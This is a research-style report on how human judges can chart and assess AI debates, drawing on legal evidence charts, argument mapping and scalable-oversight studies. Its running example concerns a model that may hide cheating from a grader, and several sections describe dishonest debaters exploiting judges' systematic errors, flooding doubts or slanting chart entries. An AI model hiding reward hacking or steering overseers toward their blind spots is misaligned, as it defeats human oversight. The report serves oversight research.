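*Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI judges who see only the text assess arguments the same way as a scoring rule. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, ranked the arguments in each debate from strongest to weakest. The study compared these rankings with those from QuAD, a close relative of DF-QuAD, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. On short debates, average agreement was 0.11 with simple instructions and 0.46 with worked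 examples and step-by-step reasoning. The latter approach reached only 0.35 on arguments from the jury-room play *Twelve Angry Men*. Agreement was lower on the two acts with more than 30 arguments than on the one with 11.

AI judges may lose track of long debates, but this result doesn't establish that they do. Every argument in the QuAD calculation started with the same score, so its rank depended only on its connections. A model that ranked a well-supported argument low because it was silly would have scored worse for doing so. These models are also much less capable than current ones. Neither study tested people, so neither shows whether a person would judge better with a graph or a computed score.

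### Comparing whole stories

All the methods so far build a verdict out of separate pieces, but the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie found that jurors arrange the evidence into a story. In their 1986 study, people who had watched a filmed murder trial explained how they were reaching a verdict. Their stories included motives and causes, and people who chose different verdicts had built different stories.

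In *Explanation-Based Decision Making* (1988), Pennington and Hastie then tested whether stories affect verdicts. Everyone received the same evidence from a murder trial, but in different orders. Each side's evidence was arranged either in the order the events had happened (story order) or in the order witnesses had testified. When only the prosecution's evidence was in story order, 78% voted to convict, compared with 31% when only the defence's was. The order alone made a difference of 47 percentage points. This is a warning to debate judges, because an AI debater can tell a good story for either side.

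In *Relative Plausibility and Its Critics* (2019), the legal scholars Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo view this habit more favorably. They argue that fact-finders at trial are supposed to compare explanations, and that probability describes this task badly. In a civil case, the side with the better explanation wins, while a criminal conviction requires a plausible account of guilt and no plausible account of innocence. Judging a debate is closer to judging a civil case, because neither debater starts with a heavier burden.

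The best single explanation can still be more likely wrong than right. Suppose the judge gives A's theory a 40% chance and each of B's three theories 20%. A's theory is twice as likely as any rival, but there is a 60% chance that one of the rivals is right. Allen and Pardo allow a party to offer several explanations together, and a judge in the M debate should group B's theories the same way.

Comparing stories helps most where Wigmore's charts work less well. Goodwin reports, from experience with students, that the charts work well when the choice is between "X did it" and "X did not do it", but less well when the other side says "Y did it, and framed X". In the first case, each item of evidence usually has its own innocent explanation, which fits on its left. In the second, one plot explains all the evidence, so the chart-maker has to repeat the whole plot beside each item or keep referring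 to a copy elsewhere on the page. Either way, readers can no longer judge the strength of a step by looking at the doubts next to it.

Hidden cheating is a rival theory of this kind. The current chart shows it as a doubt about one step, but it would explain nearly everything A could quote. A table shows this more clearly than the chart does.

| Evidence | M reduced cheating | More lenient grader | Hidden cheating |
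|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged runs fell from 80 to 32 | Expected | Expected | Expected |
| They fell in all eight task groups | Expected | Expected | Expected |
| A regrade with one set of instructions still shows the fall | Expected | Surprising | Expected |
| A code inspection shows less cheating | Expected | Surprising | Surprising |

Only the first two rows come from the transcript, and they don't help distinguish the three explanations. A's quotation that the same grader scored both sets of runs makes a change of standard slightly less likely, but it doesn't change how likely hidden cheating is.

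Dawid and colleagues draw rival stories as a chain event graph, in which each path is one possible sequence of events. Their simplest example has four paths. An attacker uses either the knife in evidence or another one, then either throws it away or cleans it and puts it in a drawer. The two sides' stories can have completely different steps, and such stories are awkward to represent in a Bayesian network. They think these graphs suit police work, but warn that they become massive in a complicated case. They took no view on the Kercher trial itself, where the court convicted Amanda Knox and Raffaele Sollecito, whom Italy's highest court later cleared.

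People who favour charts reply that charts expose gaps that a story can hide. Roberts and Aitken consider charting far more systematic than a broad narrative. B's story is that a careless lab let test tasks leak into the training data, loosened its grader's instructions and then published a flattering result. Each event leads naturally to the next, so a reader may not notice that B has no quotation to show that the lab loosened the instructions. The chart marks that gap with an A.

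The judge can use both. They can write each side's story in three or four sentences, then find each sentence's entry on the key list and see what supports it. This also limits the advantage of the better storyteller, because the judge checks both stories in the same way.

### Which method suits which debate

We found no experiment that compared these methods on people judging AI debates, so we have to choose between them based on what each method requires and where it fails.

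Weighing the evidence by eye is enough when one or two doubts decide the matter and the judge can check them directly. Assigning numbers would only add work in such cases. Many of the story debates that Michael and colleagues ran were probably like this, since a single quotation could settle the question.

Likelihood ratios are worth using when the verdict depends mostly on a few items of evidence, especially if those items might share a source or a weakness. A judge without reliable numbers can still ask how surprising the second item would be if the claim were false and the first item had already appeared. A full Bayesian network makes sense when someone has measured the important error rates, such as how often a grader misses cheating, and the judge has software and expert help.

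DF-QuAD suits large numbers of debates with many separate considerations on both sides, for instance to pick out close cases for a person to read. It is a poor choice for a single important verdict. In one of Han and colleagues' examples, about performance-enhancing drugs in sport, two rebuttals moved the final score from 0.49 to 0.53, enough to reverse the answer.

When each debater has a complete account of events, as in the detective puzzles that Liu and colleagues used, it is better to compare the stories first and chart only the steps on which they differ. The M debate is also this kind of case, although it looks like a dispute about statistics. On the current transcript, the judge should favour A only to the extent that they already thought hidden cheating and a changed grader unlikely. If they can ask for one more piece of evidence, they should ask for the code inspection, because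 a fall there would count against both of these rival explanations.

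## Who should draw the chart

The judge drew the chart of the M debate without help, which would take about two hours for a 230-word transcript. The debaters could draw it instead, since each already knows its own argument, or a separate AI system could. Either would save the judge time, but the judge would then rely on the debaters' or the system's choices about how to chart the debate.

### The judge

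The scholars who revived Wigmore's method tend to think that whoever needs the chart should draw it. Roberts and Aitken say a chart is most useful to the person who drew it, because someone with other concerns would have drawn a different one. They quote Wigmore's warning that "no one can afford to let another do his thinking for him".

The M debate supports them, because it was only while drawing the chart that the judge reworded a sub-claim and worked out how much the shared tasks could matter. Someone who is given a finished chart gets such results only if whoever drew it noticed them.

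Roberts and Aitken accept that charting a whole case can take days or weeks. Their advice to chart only the key lines of argument works for a single important decision, but it doesn't help much when developers need verdicts to train a model. At two hours each, 1,000 debates would take about a year of full-time work.

The judge's chart will also contain the judge's mistakes. Showing it to the debaters would let an honest one correct a misunderstanding, like the one that led the layperson in Irving and Askell's informal debate to side with the liar. But it would also show a dishonest debater which doubts the judge had missed. Carro and colleagues kept their judges' prior beliefs from the debaters. A judge who wants corrections could share the key list and the links but hold back any marks of belief, so that a dishonest debater would learn less, though still something, about what the judge had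 missed.

### The debaters

A debate could require each debater to submit its argument as a chart and let the opponent attack any numbered entry. Nobody appears to have tested this with human judges, but the M debate suggests what they would see. Debater A would have to show how it gets from "the grader flagged fewer runs" (6) to "the model cheated less" (2). B could then object to that step, and the judge would see whether A had replied. B would have to give evidence for its claim that the lab rewrote the grader's instructions (14A), or the judge would see that it had given none. Neither could quietly change a claim between rounds, because the original wording would be on record.

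Letting a critic draw the chart is a problem because training would reward any feature of the chart that wins verdicts. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters trained with current methods will exploit the judge by default unless the rules restrict them. Their critic learned to write at length, and a critic that filed charts would learn some other way to win.

Debaters might word entries in their own favor. If a quotation shows only that twelve tasks appear in both sets, A could file this as "a trivial overlap" and B could file it as "a contaminated test". French magistrates who tried charting also complained of biased wording. One remedy is to let the opponent propose a neutral version of any entry, and to print both versions if the two sides can't agree.

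A self-serving division is harder to spot. A could make "flagged runs fell" its sub-claim in place of "the model cheated less". Every entry in that branch would be true and backed by a quotation, but the branch would leave out the inference from fewer flagged runs to less cheating, which hidden cheating calls into question. B would find nothing false if it could only attack existing entries, so the rules have to let the opponent add a missing entry or argue that the sub-claims do not establish the main claim. Even then, a dishonest debater could file an obfuscated argument, the problem that Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed their prover–estimator protocol to solve.

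A debater could also raise a large number of weak doubts. If raising a doubt takes 20 words and answering one takes 60, a turn of 300 words has room for 15 doubts but only five answers. Ten doubts would have no answer opposite them, and a judge might take the empty space for a concession. A limit of five doubts a side would prevent this, but like Kenton and colleagues' word limit, it could block a good objection, because the sixth doubt may be the one that matters. Allowing debaters to swap a doubt for a better one would reduce this risk.

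### Mistakes that judges share

These tactics work best when judges make the same mistakes repeatedly. In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026), a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, argues that debaters can steer an argument towards the judge's blind spots. A judge's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well they will judge a debate. Suppose a judge assesses 95 of every 100 kinds of step correctly and always gets the other five wrong. A debater that has learned which five can build every argument around one of them. This is easier if the debater also draws the chart, because it then chooses the steps.

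Asking the same judge again won't correct a systematic error. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* distinguishes random noise in human answers, which a procedure can overcome by sampling enough answers, from systematic error, which needs some other defence.

Judges also cannot be relied on to notice the manipulation. In Liu and colleagues' detective debates, only 30% of the people who read a manipulated debate could say afterwards which side had been altered. Those who could were less likely to have chosen that side (48% against 63%). But they were asked after giving their verdict, and some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it, so the difference does not show that noticing the manipulation protected them.

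Voudouris proposes replacing the single judge with a jury, and warns that this helps only if the jurors' errors are fairly independent. For example, if each juror has a 60% chance of being right and they err independently, a majority of three is right about 65% of the time and a majority of seven about 71%. If a debater has steered the argument to a point on which each juror has only a 40% chance of being right, a majority of three is right about 35% of the time and a majority of seven about 29%, so adding jurors makes the verdict less likely to be right.

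Carro and colleagues tested several kinds of jury. Human juries did best with a vote weighted by each juror's confidence, which raised accuracy from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Panels of AI judges did not improve when they grew from three members to seven, and when the researchers gave most of a panel the same false belief, the majority vote preserved it.

Discussion had mixed effects on the AI panels. In seven-member panels built from a single model, 16.5% of minority judges with the right answer abandoned it during discussion, while only 8.6% of minority judges with a wrong answer corrected it. In panels that combined different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. If jurors chart a debate, they should probably come from different backgrounds and finish their charts before comparing them. Using three jurors instead of one also triples the hours required.

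### A separate AI system

An AI system with no side in the debate could draw the chart in seconds. Researchers in argument mining, the field that extracts arguments from text by computer, usually divide the job into stages. *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (Bąba and Chudziak, 2026) describes systems that first pick out the claims and premises, then link them, and finally add the details a formal model requires, such as the type of each argument and its exceptions.

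For A's second turn in the M debate, the first stage should identify the premise that twelve tasks are 3% of the test and the conclusion that such a small overlap cannot explain the fall. The second stage should record that the premise supports the conclusion and that the conclusion attacks B's objection. The third might label this an argument from quantity.

Mistakes carry forward from one stage to the next. For example, B says only that the model "may have" learned to cheat without writing about it. If the first stage leaves this out as a passing remark, the later stages can't link it to anything, and the chart will omit a doubt that could explain the whole fall.

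Most such systems rely on a second AI system to review the result. Bąba and Chudziak tested one of these reviewers on 112 short texts for which people had already drawn correct graphs. They planted one fault at a time by deleting a required field, giving two entries the same number, adding a link to an entry that did not exist, or making claims support each other in a circle. The reviewer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, saw each graph three times. It caught 96% of the missing fields and 97% of the circles at least once, and all the duplicate numbers and broken links.

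The reviewer did worse on the graphs without faults. It objected to 11 of the 112, almost one in ten, and its verdict changed between identical requests for 6.2% of them. If 5 of every 100 charts had a structural fault, the reviewer would catch about five and also object to about nine sound ones, so most of its objections would be mistaken.

The false objections were more common in graphs that contained an exception, a premise that blocks an argument (13.8%, against 5.6% in graphs without one). The reviewer sometimes mistook such a premise for support. This is especially worrying for evidence charts, because explaining away works much like an exception.

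An ordinary program finds all four kinds of fault without false alarms, in about a thousandth of a second. Bąba and Chudziak therefore propose checking graphs in layers:

1. A program checks the fields, numbers and links, and confirms that the text of every entry appears in the source.
2. A logic solver works out whether the main claim survives the attacks on it, and flags the graph if it doesn't.
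3. An AI reviewer considers only what the first two cannot decide, such as whether the graph matches the meaning of the text.
4. AI systems debate the points on which the reviewer is unsure, and a person settles whatever remains.

They have measured only the program and the reviewer so far, on graphs of three to ten entries. The second layer also suits a single author's text better than a debate. An author presumably believes that their main claim survives, but one of two debaters has to lose, so a chart that shows a debater's claim defeated may be right.

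In the same study, when a field had a fixed list of permitted values, an AI system always chose from the list. But the type of argument was a free-text field with only an informal instruction to use a standard classification, and 24 of the 112 graphs had an invalid entry there. A judge who asks for a chart should therefore specify the permitted marks, such as A, G and N. The judge should also ask for the exact words and turn behind each entry, so that a program can match them to the transcript.

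All the planted faults were faults of form. A chart of the M debate that left out hidden cheating could pass every exact check.

### Maps that an AI draws of its own reasoning

Nowak, Bickov and colleagues (2026), in *Glassbox*, built a chat system that gives argument maps with its answers. There are four kinds of map. Propositional maps connect formulas by rules of logic, Toulmin maps follow Toulmin's scheme, and Bayesian maps include probabilities. The fourth kind scores arguments much as DF-QuAD does. The system can select the kind of map for each question, or omit the map if none is needed.

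While the model produces the answer, a panel of AI judges votes on the map, and the model repairs any map that fails. If the repairs keep failing, the user sees the last version anyway, with the votes. Users can also change the Bayesian and scored maps. In the demonstration, a researcher asks whether to accept a fourth request that month to review papers, and the case for accepting starts at 40% on the map. One argument is that the researcher has the capacity. The researcher raises its confidence from 0.60 to 0.90, which lifts the figure to 52%. The model then accepts the change and drops an opposing argument, and the figure rises to 63%. The researcher may well have corrected a wrong assumption, but someone who wanted to accept all along could have got the same result, with no opponent to object.

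Nowak and colleagues compared the maps with ordinary step-by-step reasoning on three sets of questions, with the AI panel switched off. HellaSwag questions involve picking the most plausible continuation of a passage, the HLE questions are multiple-choice questions from an expert-level exam, and StrategyQA questions take several unstated steps to answer. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

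| Model and question set | Step by step | System chooses the map | Lowest and highest of the four maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, HellaSwag | 90.0 | 89.8 | 86.5 to 91.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, HLE | 20.2 | 18.3 | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, StrategyQA | 84.6 | 83.6 | 79.5 to 85.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, HellaSwag | 85.8 | 86.5 | 85.8 to 86.2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, HLE | 25.6 | 26.3 | 25.6 to 28.6 |
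| Claude Haiku 5.5, StrategyQA | 84.6 | 83.6 | 82.8 to 84.3 |

When the system chose the map, accuracy stayed within two percentage points of step-by-step reasoning. A poorly chosen kind of map lowered DeepSeek's accuracy by up to five points. These figures measure the accuracy of the model's own answers, not whether the map helps a person judge them, though Nowak and colleagues cite earlier studies in which argument maps improved readers' comprehension. The researchers also haven't compared the AI panel's votes with human ratings.

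They also warn that a map shows the reasoning a model states, which may differ from the computation that produced its answer. This difference matters less for a debater's chart than for most uses of Glassbox. A debater argues for the side it was given, so the judge needs to check whether the argument is sound, not why the debater made it. The difference matters more when an AI system judges a debate and maps its own reasons, because the map could look sound even if the length of one side's speeches had swayed the verdict.

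### Checking a ready-made chart

In a debate as short as the M example, the judge may as well draw the chart. For a long transcript, it makes more sense to have a separate AI system draft the chart, let both debaters point out entries that misreport what they said, and have the judge check the result. Nobody has tested the following routine.

Before looking at the draft, the judge should read the transcript and write down the main claim and sub-claims. This takes a few minutes and gives them a list to compare with the draft's. In the M debate, a judge who had written "the model cheated less" would notice if the draft had only "flagged runs fell".

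Next, the judge traces some of the entries back to the transcript, checking that the speaker said each one, that the wording does not overstate the source, and that the link points to the right claim. Random checks will probably miss a single wrong entry in a long chart, so the judge should also check the entries that matter most. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes a theoretical protocol that uses a similar idea. The opponent only has to understand the argument well enough to sample the parts the outcome is most sensitive to, and does not need to know which of the other side's answers are wrong. On the M chart, the judge would look up the counts of flagged runs [7] before the quotation about the eight task groups [24], which hardly affects the verdict.

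Some evidence supports going back to the facts. Among the people in the detective study who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Liu and colleagues caution that this does not prove directing other judges to the evidence would make them more accurate.

Tracing entries back to the transcript cannot reveal what the chart leaves out. To find omissions, the judge has to choose passages from the transcript and look for them on the chart. The best passages to choose are each side's last word on a disputed point and any objection made briefly and never repeated, such as B's two sentences about hidden cheating, which a draft could lose. If the chart omits a reply, the doubt that reply answers will look stronger than it is.

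Checking twelve entries and twelve passages at five minutes each takes two hours. Drawing a chart of 100 entries at five minutes per entry takes more than eight hours.

For an important verdict, the judge can also ask for two charts of the same transcript, one making the best case for each side. Entries that appear on both in similar wording need little further attention, and the judge can look up those that appear on only one. Varying which chart comes first would be sensible, because judges in the detective study were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Comparing the charts will miss anything that both omit, such as the assumption that nothing else changed (5A), which is another reason for the judge to write the sub-claims first.

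Barstad's *Alignment with argument networks and assessment predictions* takes the comparison of opposing charts much further. AI systems would build networks of small arguments, each short enough for a person to judge whether its conclusion follows. Because a network could have far more steps than people have time to rate, other systems would predict people's ratings, and a formula would turn the predictions into a score. The formula would be trustworthy only if AI systems could not build high-scoring networks for two contradictory conclusions. The proposal is for AI systems far more capable than people, and it needs accurate predictions of people's ratings. It would also have trouble with the systematic errors that Voudouris describes. If people reliably accept a certain kind of bad step, accurate predictions will give that step a high rating. And if the step supports only the false conclusion,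 the contradiction meant to expose the problem may never appear.

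## How long charting takes to learn and what students gain

Law teachers who use Wigmore's method think most graduates can learn the basics in about a dozen hours of classes. Searches found no law course that tested whether charting made its students better at judging evidence. Teachers of argument mapping have tested their students' reasoning before and after their courses, but those courses take several times as long.

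### Teaching charts to law students

Wigmore taught charting at Northwestern in a class called Evidence I, and his textbook on it went through three editions between 1913 and 1937. Goodwin reports that the book had almost no visible effect on American legal education. David Schum, whose background was in engineering and intelligence analysis, found it in a library basement in the late 1960s and began recommending it to people who study decisions.

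Law schools took up the method again in the 1980s. William Twining started a postgraduate course in London, then joined Terry Anderson, a former trial lawyer, to teach a similar one in Miami. They published a textbook in 1991, and Schum joined them for the 2005 edition. Schum and Peter Tillers of Cardozo Law School in New York also wrote articles that introduced the method to other legal scholars. According to Roberts and Aitken, at least a dozen teachers in six countries had used these materials by 2014. Twining estimated that at least 1,500 people had completed a course and that most of them had gone into legal practice. Nobody has collected systematic data on whether they still draw charts.

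Roberts and Aitken say that most law graduates can pick up and apply the basics of charting after 10 or 12 hours of classroom instruction and examples. They compare charting to touch-typing, which takes some effort at first and improves with practice. They base the estimate on teaching experience and cite no test results for it.

Learning the method can take much less time than using it. One student sent Goodwin a chart with 613 numbered propositions, which would take about 51 hours at five minutes each. One of Twining's students made a chart 37 feet long.

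Palmer describes how he and his colleagues redesigned evidence teaching at Melbourne. They first tried the new course in a graduate programme that admitted 24 students a year. The first three of its twelve three-hour classes were a short introduction that dealt only with facts and ignored the rules of admissibility. Students worked from the file of an invented murder case. They wrote a chronology and a theory of the case in the first class, and analysed single items of evidence in the second. In the third, after six hours of groundwork, they put the whole case together as a narrative, an outline or a chart.

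Palmer's evidence that the redesign worked is mostly student satisfaction. In a survey of the larger undergraduate course (80% response rate), 89% of students agreed at least to some extent that analysing a realistic case file tested their learning better than an ordinary exam question. They were judging the assessment rather than charting itself, and they could submit an outline with their analysis instead of a chart. Some students also said that focusing on facts had improved their general thinking and arguing, which Palmer reports as anecdote.

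Connolly (2009), in *Fact management and decision-making skills*, adapted the chart for business students, who often struggle with the legal problems that law tutors set them. Connolly argues that these students will also need to identify issues, organise facts and reach decisions at work. This argument supports teaching the method but doesn't measure what students gain from it.

### What beginners get wrong

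Roberts and Aitken describe beginners' faults such as trying to list everything. Teachers of argument mapping report another mistake that is harder to cure. Twardy (2004), in *Argument Maps Improve Critical Thinking*, found that students' most common mistake was drawing the parts of one reason as separate reasons. For example, "Socrates is human" supports "Socrates is mortal" only together with "all humans are mortal". A student who gives each premise its own arrow implies that if one fails, the other still supports the conclusion.

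The same mistake would mislead a judge in the M debate. B bases the objection about hidden cheating on two claims, [9] and (10A). If the judge drew them as separate reasons, the quotation in [9] would seem to support the objection even if (10A) were false.

Twardy's students used a check called the Rabbit Rule, devised by the philosopher Neil Thomason: "You can't conclude something about rabbits if you haven't been talking about rabbits." Every important term in a conclusion must also appear in each reason for it. Suppose a judge writes that the model cheated less because the grader flagged fewer runs. The word "cheated" is in the conclusion but not in the reason, so the argument is missing the premise that the grader's flags are a reliable sign of cheating.

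Twardy says all the students knew the rule by heart but probably broke it in any map they drew during the first half of the semester. Ten or 12 hours may therefore be enough to learn what a good chart looks like, but not to draw one reliably. Students spotted violations much more easily in other people's maps than in their own, which is a good reason for trainee judges to check one another's charts.

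### The gains in argument-mapping courses

Several of Palmer's students drew their charts with Reason!Able, a program the philosopher Tim van Gelder had designed at the same university for a first-year critical thinking course. Students on that course spent most of the semester turning short passages into maps. The argument in one of the easiest passages was that the United States had not declared war on al-Qaeda, because states declare war only on other states and al-Qaeda isn't one.

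van Gelder, Bissett and Cumming (2004), in *Cultivating Expertise in Informal Reasoning*, measured what students gained in 2002 and 2003. Each student took one version of the California Critical Thinking Skills Test at the start of the 12 weeks and another at the end. The test has 34 multiple-choice questions, and the average score rose from 18.8 to 22.4. To compare gains across tests, researchers divide them by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary between people. The gain here was 0.80 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to the 79th percentile.

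The course had no control group, so the researchers estimated how much the students would have improved anyway. They used studies of other first-year students to put this at 0.3, which leaves a gain of about 0.5 from the course. But Twardy's figure for a first semester at university was only 0.17, and van Gelder later used 0.11, which would raise the gain from the course to 0.69. The average also leaves out 60 of the 292 students, who did not take both tests. If those students had lost interest, the true gain was smaller.

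Twardy became involved when philosophers at Monash University doubted that the maps were responsible for the gains and agreed to compare their students' progress with van Gelder's. The Monash students started slightly ahead but gained far less. The larger gains might still have been due to van Gelder, who had designed the course and was its only lecturer. Twardy, then an inexperienced outsider, took over the lectures and by his own account taught the first half badly. The students still gained 0.72 standard deviations.

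Twardy's result makes it unlikely that the gains depended on one gifted lecturer, although van Gelder led two of the nine discussion groups and had written the materials. It is weaker as a second measurement because the two results probably come from many of the same students. Twardy appears to have taught the 2002 class, one of the two that van Gelder and colleagues studied.

van Gelder (2015), in *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills*, pooled 26 before-and-after studies of one-semester courses in Australia, Europe and the United States. They included work by Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart, published in 2011 and 2012, and many unpublished results. The average gain was about 0.7 standard deviations, rising to 0.85 in the 15 courses that used mapping most intensively. For comparison, he cites a review of 117 studies in which college teaching of critical thinking, by any method,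 produced an average gain of 0.34. The advantage of mapping over other teaching is then about 0.36, roughly half the headline figure. Even that comes from subtracting averages across different students and tests, and van Gelder described the analysis as work in progress.

The best comparison group comes from a Princeton study, *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (2018). Cullen, Fan and colleagues taught a 12-week seminar to 105 first-year students in groups of 15. Students mapped arguments from published philosophy papers, with up to three instructors in the room and weekly written comments on their work. The comparison group was 56 other first-year students, many of whom had wanted to join the seminar but could not get a place.

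Both groups answered logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, at the start and at the end. The seminar students got 2.6 more questions right the second time and the comparison students got 0.5 more, a difference of 0.71 standard deviations. But the seminar students had started 1.5 questions behind, and people with low scores tend to improve on a second attempt. After the researchers adjusted for this, the seminar's advantage fell from 2.1 questions to 1.5. The comparison students had either volunteered or received $20, so they may also have tried less hard the second time.

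| Source | Course | Time | Compared with | Test | Gain in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| van Gelder and colleagues | Melbourne, 232 students | 12 weeks, under 100 hours | Published averages | California test | 0.80, about 0.5 of it from the course |
| Twardy | Melbourne, about 135 students | One semester | Other courses | California test | 0.72 |
| van Gelder | 26 courses, pooled | One semester each | Published averages | Several | About 0.7 |
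| Cullen and colleagues | Princeton, 105 students | 12 weeks, at least 10 hours a week | 56 other students | LSAT questions | 0.71 more than the other students |

The measured gain also depends on the test. Cullen and colleagues point out that the two versions of the California test differ in difficulty and share some questions, either unchanged or barely altered. They also cite studies in which students took both the California test and LSAT questions, and gained only a third as much on the LSAT questions. If that ratio held at Melbourne, the gain of 0.80 would have been about 0.27 on LSAT questions.

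### Practice or diagrams?

People who taught the Melbourne course have offered two competing explanations for its results. Twardy credits the maps. Van Gelder and colleagues designed their study to test the theory that people become experts at chess, tennis or reasoning through long, graded exercises with feedback. They used maps because the software could guide students and because an instructor can see on a map exactly where a student has gone wrong.

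The software recorded how long each student worked. Students who practised more gained more (a correlation of 0.31), and every ten extra hours was associated with nearly two more correct answers. But practice time accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in gains, and keen students may both practise more and learn faster. Since almost all of the practice was mapping, we can't tell from the records whether the same hours spent on written outlines would have worked as well.

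Twardy mentions a survey of 62 introductory physics courses, in which students gained 2.18 standard deviations with interactive teaching and 0.88 with traditional teaching. Physics is easier to improve than general reasoning, but a difference that large suggests that teaching style can matter a lot. It is therefore risky to credit the diagrams for the results of a course that also changed how students practised.

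In the study by Cullen and colleagues, the comparison students had no training in analysing arguments, so the seminar's advantage could come from the diagrams, the weekly feedback or the extra hours. The researchers acknowledge this problem. When they published, they were already running laboratory experiments in which one group learned from diagrams and another from prose.

Van Gelder wrote in 2015 that nobody had run a large randomised trial comparing a mapping course with a similar course without maps. Searches found none published since. A review by Davies, Barnett and van Gelder, *Using Computer-Aided Argument Mapping to Teach Reasoning*, covers intelligence analysts as well as students, but it also relies on before-and-after gains compared with those of comparison groups or with averages from other reviews.

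### From a test score to a verdict

Van Gelder and colleagues argue that their students learned something general, because the test questions looked nothing like the exercises. Twardy describes a typical question, in which students read that Susan and Andrew eat out whenever Mark is late for dinner, then say what must follow. Students who had spent a semester mapping passages of prose got better at questions like this, so the skill transferred to some extent.

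Judging a debate is even less like the exercises. A test question supplies all the relevant facts and has an answer that follows from them. In the M debate, the judge has to decide how far to trust a claim without a quotation, how likely a model is to hide its cheating, and what to make of records that neither side produced. Two skilled opponents are also trying to influence the judge's answer. The tests in these studies measured none of this.

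Writing essays is somewhat closer to the judge's task. Cullen and colleagues had a grader score essays by 15 seminar students and 44 students from a philosophy lecture course, without knowing who wrote them. Both groups had the same reading and essay topics. The seminar students scored 0.87 standard deviations higher, and the largest difference was in how well they understood the arguments. But there were no essays from before the course, so some of the gap may already have existed. *Improving First-Year Writing Using Argument Diagramming* (2015) also reports a benefit to students' argumentative writing, which remained after the researchers controlled for several other possible causes.

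Judging an argument requires understanding it, but a person can describe both sides accurately and still believe the wrong one. In *Teaching Critical Thinking* (2005), van Gelder warned that students must practise transferring a skill to new settings and that people tend to hold on to what they already believe. Both points suggest that trainee judges should practise on debates, including some where the right answer is the one they find less appealing.

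### Planning a course for debate judges

A short course could have 10 to 12 hours of teaching and about five hours of practice, enough to chart two debates as short as the M example and get half an hour of feedback on each. A capable graduate could probably then chart a short debate in a way that is readable enough for someone else to find the mistakes. Organisers should not count on any improvement in general reasoning. If gains were proportional to time, 12 hours would produce at most about a tenth of a standard deviation, but van Gelder and colleagues suggest that progress may be slow at first and speed up later.

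The evidence suggests that a measurable gain in reasoning takes a course of roughly 50 to 120 hours. The lower figure is based on Melbourne students' estimates of 4.7 hours a week, and the upper on the Princeton seminar's minimum of ten hours a week. A planner could expect such a course to raise reasoning test scores by 0.2 to 0.7 standard deviations. The upper figure is the Princeton result, and the lower is a third of Melbourne's 0.5, reduced in case the California test overstates the gain.

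The short course would take 50 judges about 800 hours in total, and the long one 2,500 to 6,000. Finding instructors may be harder than finding that time. Van Gelder considers the shortage of people who can give good feedback on maps a main obstacle to wider use, and even with its software, Melbourne needed a tutor for every 16 to 19 students. Both universities take unusually able students, who were working for a grade or had competed for a place, so paid judges recruited online might gain less.

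The plan should assume that charting does not improve verdicts until someone measures its effect. The organisers could measure it by having a second group judge debates for the same number of hours, with feedback but no charts, and then testing both groups on new debates. They should test both groups again some months later, because the Melbourne and Princeton studies did no testing beyond three weeks after the end of the semester and so don't show whether the gains last.

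## What happened when magistrates, analysts and safety engineers used charts

Between 2018 and 2020, Leclerc and colleagues worked with France's national school for magistrates to find out whether working magistrates could use evidence charts. Earlier work on Wigmore's method mostly relied on published judgments, in which a court had already picked out the facts that mattered. Leclerc and colleagues gave 15 serving magistrates two complete case files, as a court would receive them.

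Before the first session, held in Lyon in September 2019, each magistrate read the file on the stabbing case and gave a verdict. The researchers call the defendant Lambert. They used his case to teach their three-level chart, then adjusted the method after hearing the magistrates' reactions. In November the same group met in Grenoble and charted a theft case. The magistrates discussed the method after each day of training and filled in a questionnaire at the end.

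### What the magistrates gained

The theft case concerned a 19-year-old hotel chambermaid, whom the researchers call Caro, and a guest's watch worth €30,000. Caro had gone back into the guest's room after cleaning it. She said she had only closed a window, which investigators thought should take 25 seconds. According to a police summary of the corridor camera footage, she was in the room for two minutes, which made her look like a liar. But according to a detailed log of the same footage, also in the file, she was there for only 18 seconds. Charting put both documents under the same fact, which made the conflict plain.

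The chart also separated what the police had found from what they had inferred. Caro's phone held only four text messages, all sent after the theft. The police concluded that she had deleted others, and that she had done so to hide her guilt. The first inference rests on the assumption that a 19-year-old sends a lot of messages, and it has some further support because Caro admitted exchanging messages that were no longer on the phone. The second rests on the assumption that people who delete messages while under suspicion are concealing evidence. That assumption is much weaker, since people delete messages for many reasons.

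A third benefit Leclerc and colleagues found was that charts helped magistrates justify acquittals. These judgments are hard to write because the court has to explain why the evidence falls short. Caro's chart showed that the cameras proved she entered the room, but that there was no direct evidence she took the watch.

These are the researchers' observations from a study with no control group. Without a chart, magistrates tended to list points for the prosecution and the defence separately, which makes a contradiction between two documents easy to miss. But a careful reader might have noticed the 18 seconds without one. The study also could not measure accuracy, because nobody knows for certain who stabbed the victim or who took the watch.

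### Missing evidence and loaded wording

The police never found the knife used in the stabbing, and they failed to follow up a neighbour's report of someone leaving the building and getting into a green car. Both gaps mattered to the magistrates, and the appeal court that acquitted Lambert thought the police should have investigated the third person more fully. But the French chart is built upwards from evidence in the file, so it had no place for either gap.

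A chart could record both gaps with the mark N, which the chart of the M debate uses for evidence that nobody produced, but the mark would not show how to weigh them. In a criminal trial, a poor investigation helps the defendant because the prosecution has to prove its case. Debaters usually have equal burdens of proof, so a debate judge has to ask which side could have produced the missing evidence and whether it had a reason not to.

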